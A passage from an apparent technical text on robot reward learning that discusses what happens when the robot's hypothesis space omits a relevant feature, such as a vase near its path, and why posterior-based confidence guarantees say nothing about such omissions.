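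An open-ended question could reveal the missing feature. The robot might show the two paths and ask whether anything else about them matters. This works only if the user notices the vase and thinks to mention it. Shah's work suggests that people often forget to mention things that should stay as they are. The robot also has to turn the reply into something it can measure. Open-ended questions therefore seem most useful when the robot has evidence that its model doesn't fit, because it can then ask about the choice it failed to predict.

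### When a wrong model still gives the right decision

An incomplete hypothesis space doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If both routes pass equally close to the vase, its effect cancels out, just as the cherry's value did in the food example. The omission is also harmless if the fastest, smoothest route avoids the vase, or if the user values speed enough to accept the risk. In Bobu and colleagues' experiment, a robot that learned to avoid the laptop could also keep the cup away from the person's body. This fits the earlier finding from decision-focused learning that a model of the wrong form can still lead to the right choices.

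A designer who knows that the omission is harmless can therefore use the simpler model and save questions, but the robot can't tell whether the omission is harmless. Suppose it has learned the correct speed weight of +1 and has to choose between a fast and a slow route in each of two rooms. The first room has no vase, so the fast route is the right choice. In the second, the vase stands on the fast route, and taking that route has a regret of 2. The robot's features have the same values in both rooms, so it calculates the same posterior, chooses the fast route and expects zero regret in both.

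The same limit applies to the stopping rules and guarantees in earlier sections. ActiveVaR's 95% confidence, Bajgar and colleagues' probability of $1-\delta$ and the proofs for decision regions all concern reward functions the learner can represent. More answers to the same kind of question can narrow the posterior, but they don't make it more likely that the hypothesis space contains the true reward. Evidence about that has to come from outside the calculation, such as a prediction that fails on a random question, a correction that no hypothesis explains, or a user who complains about the vase.
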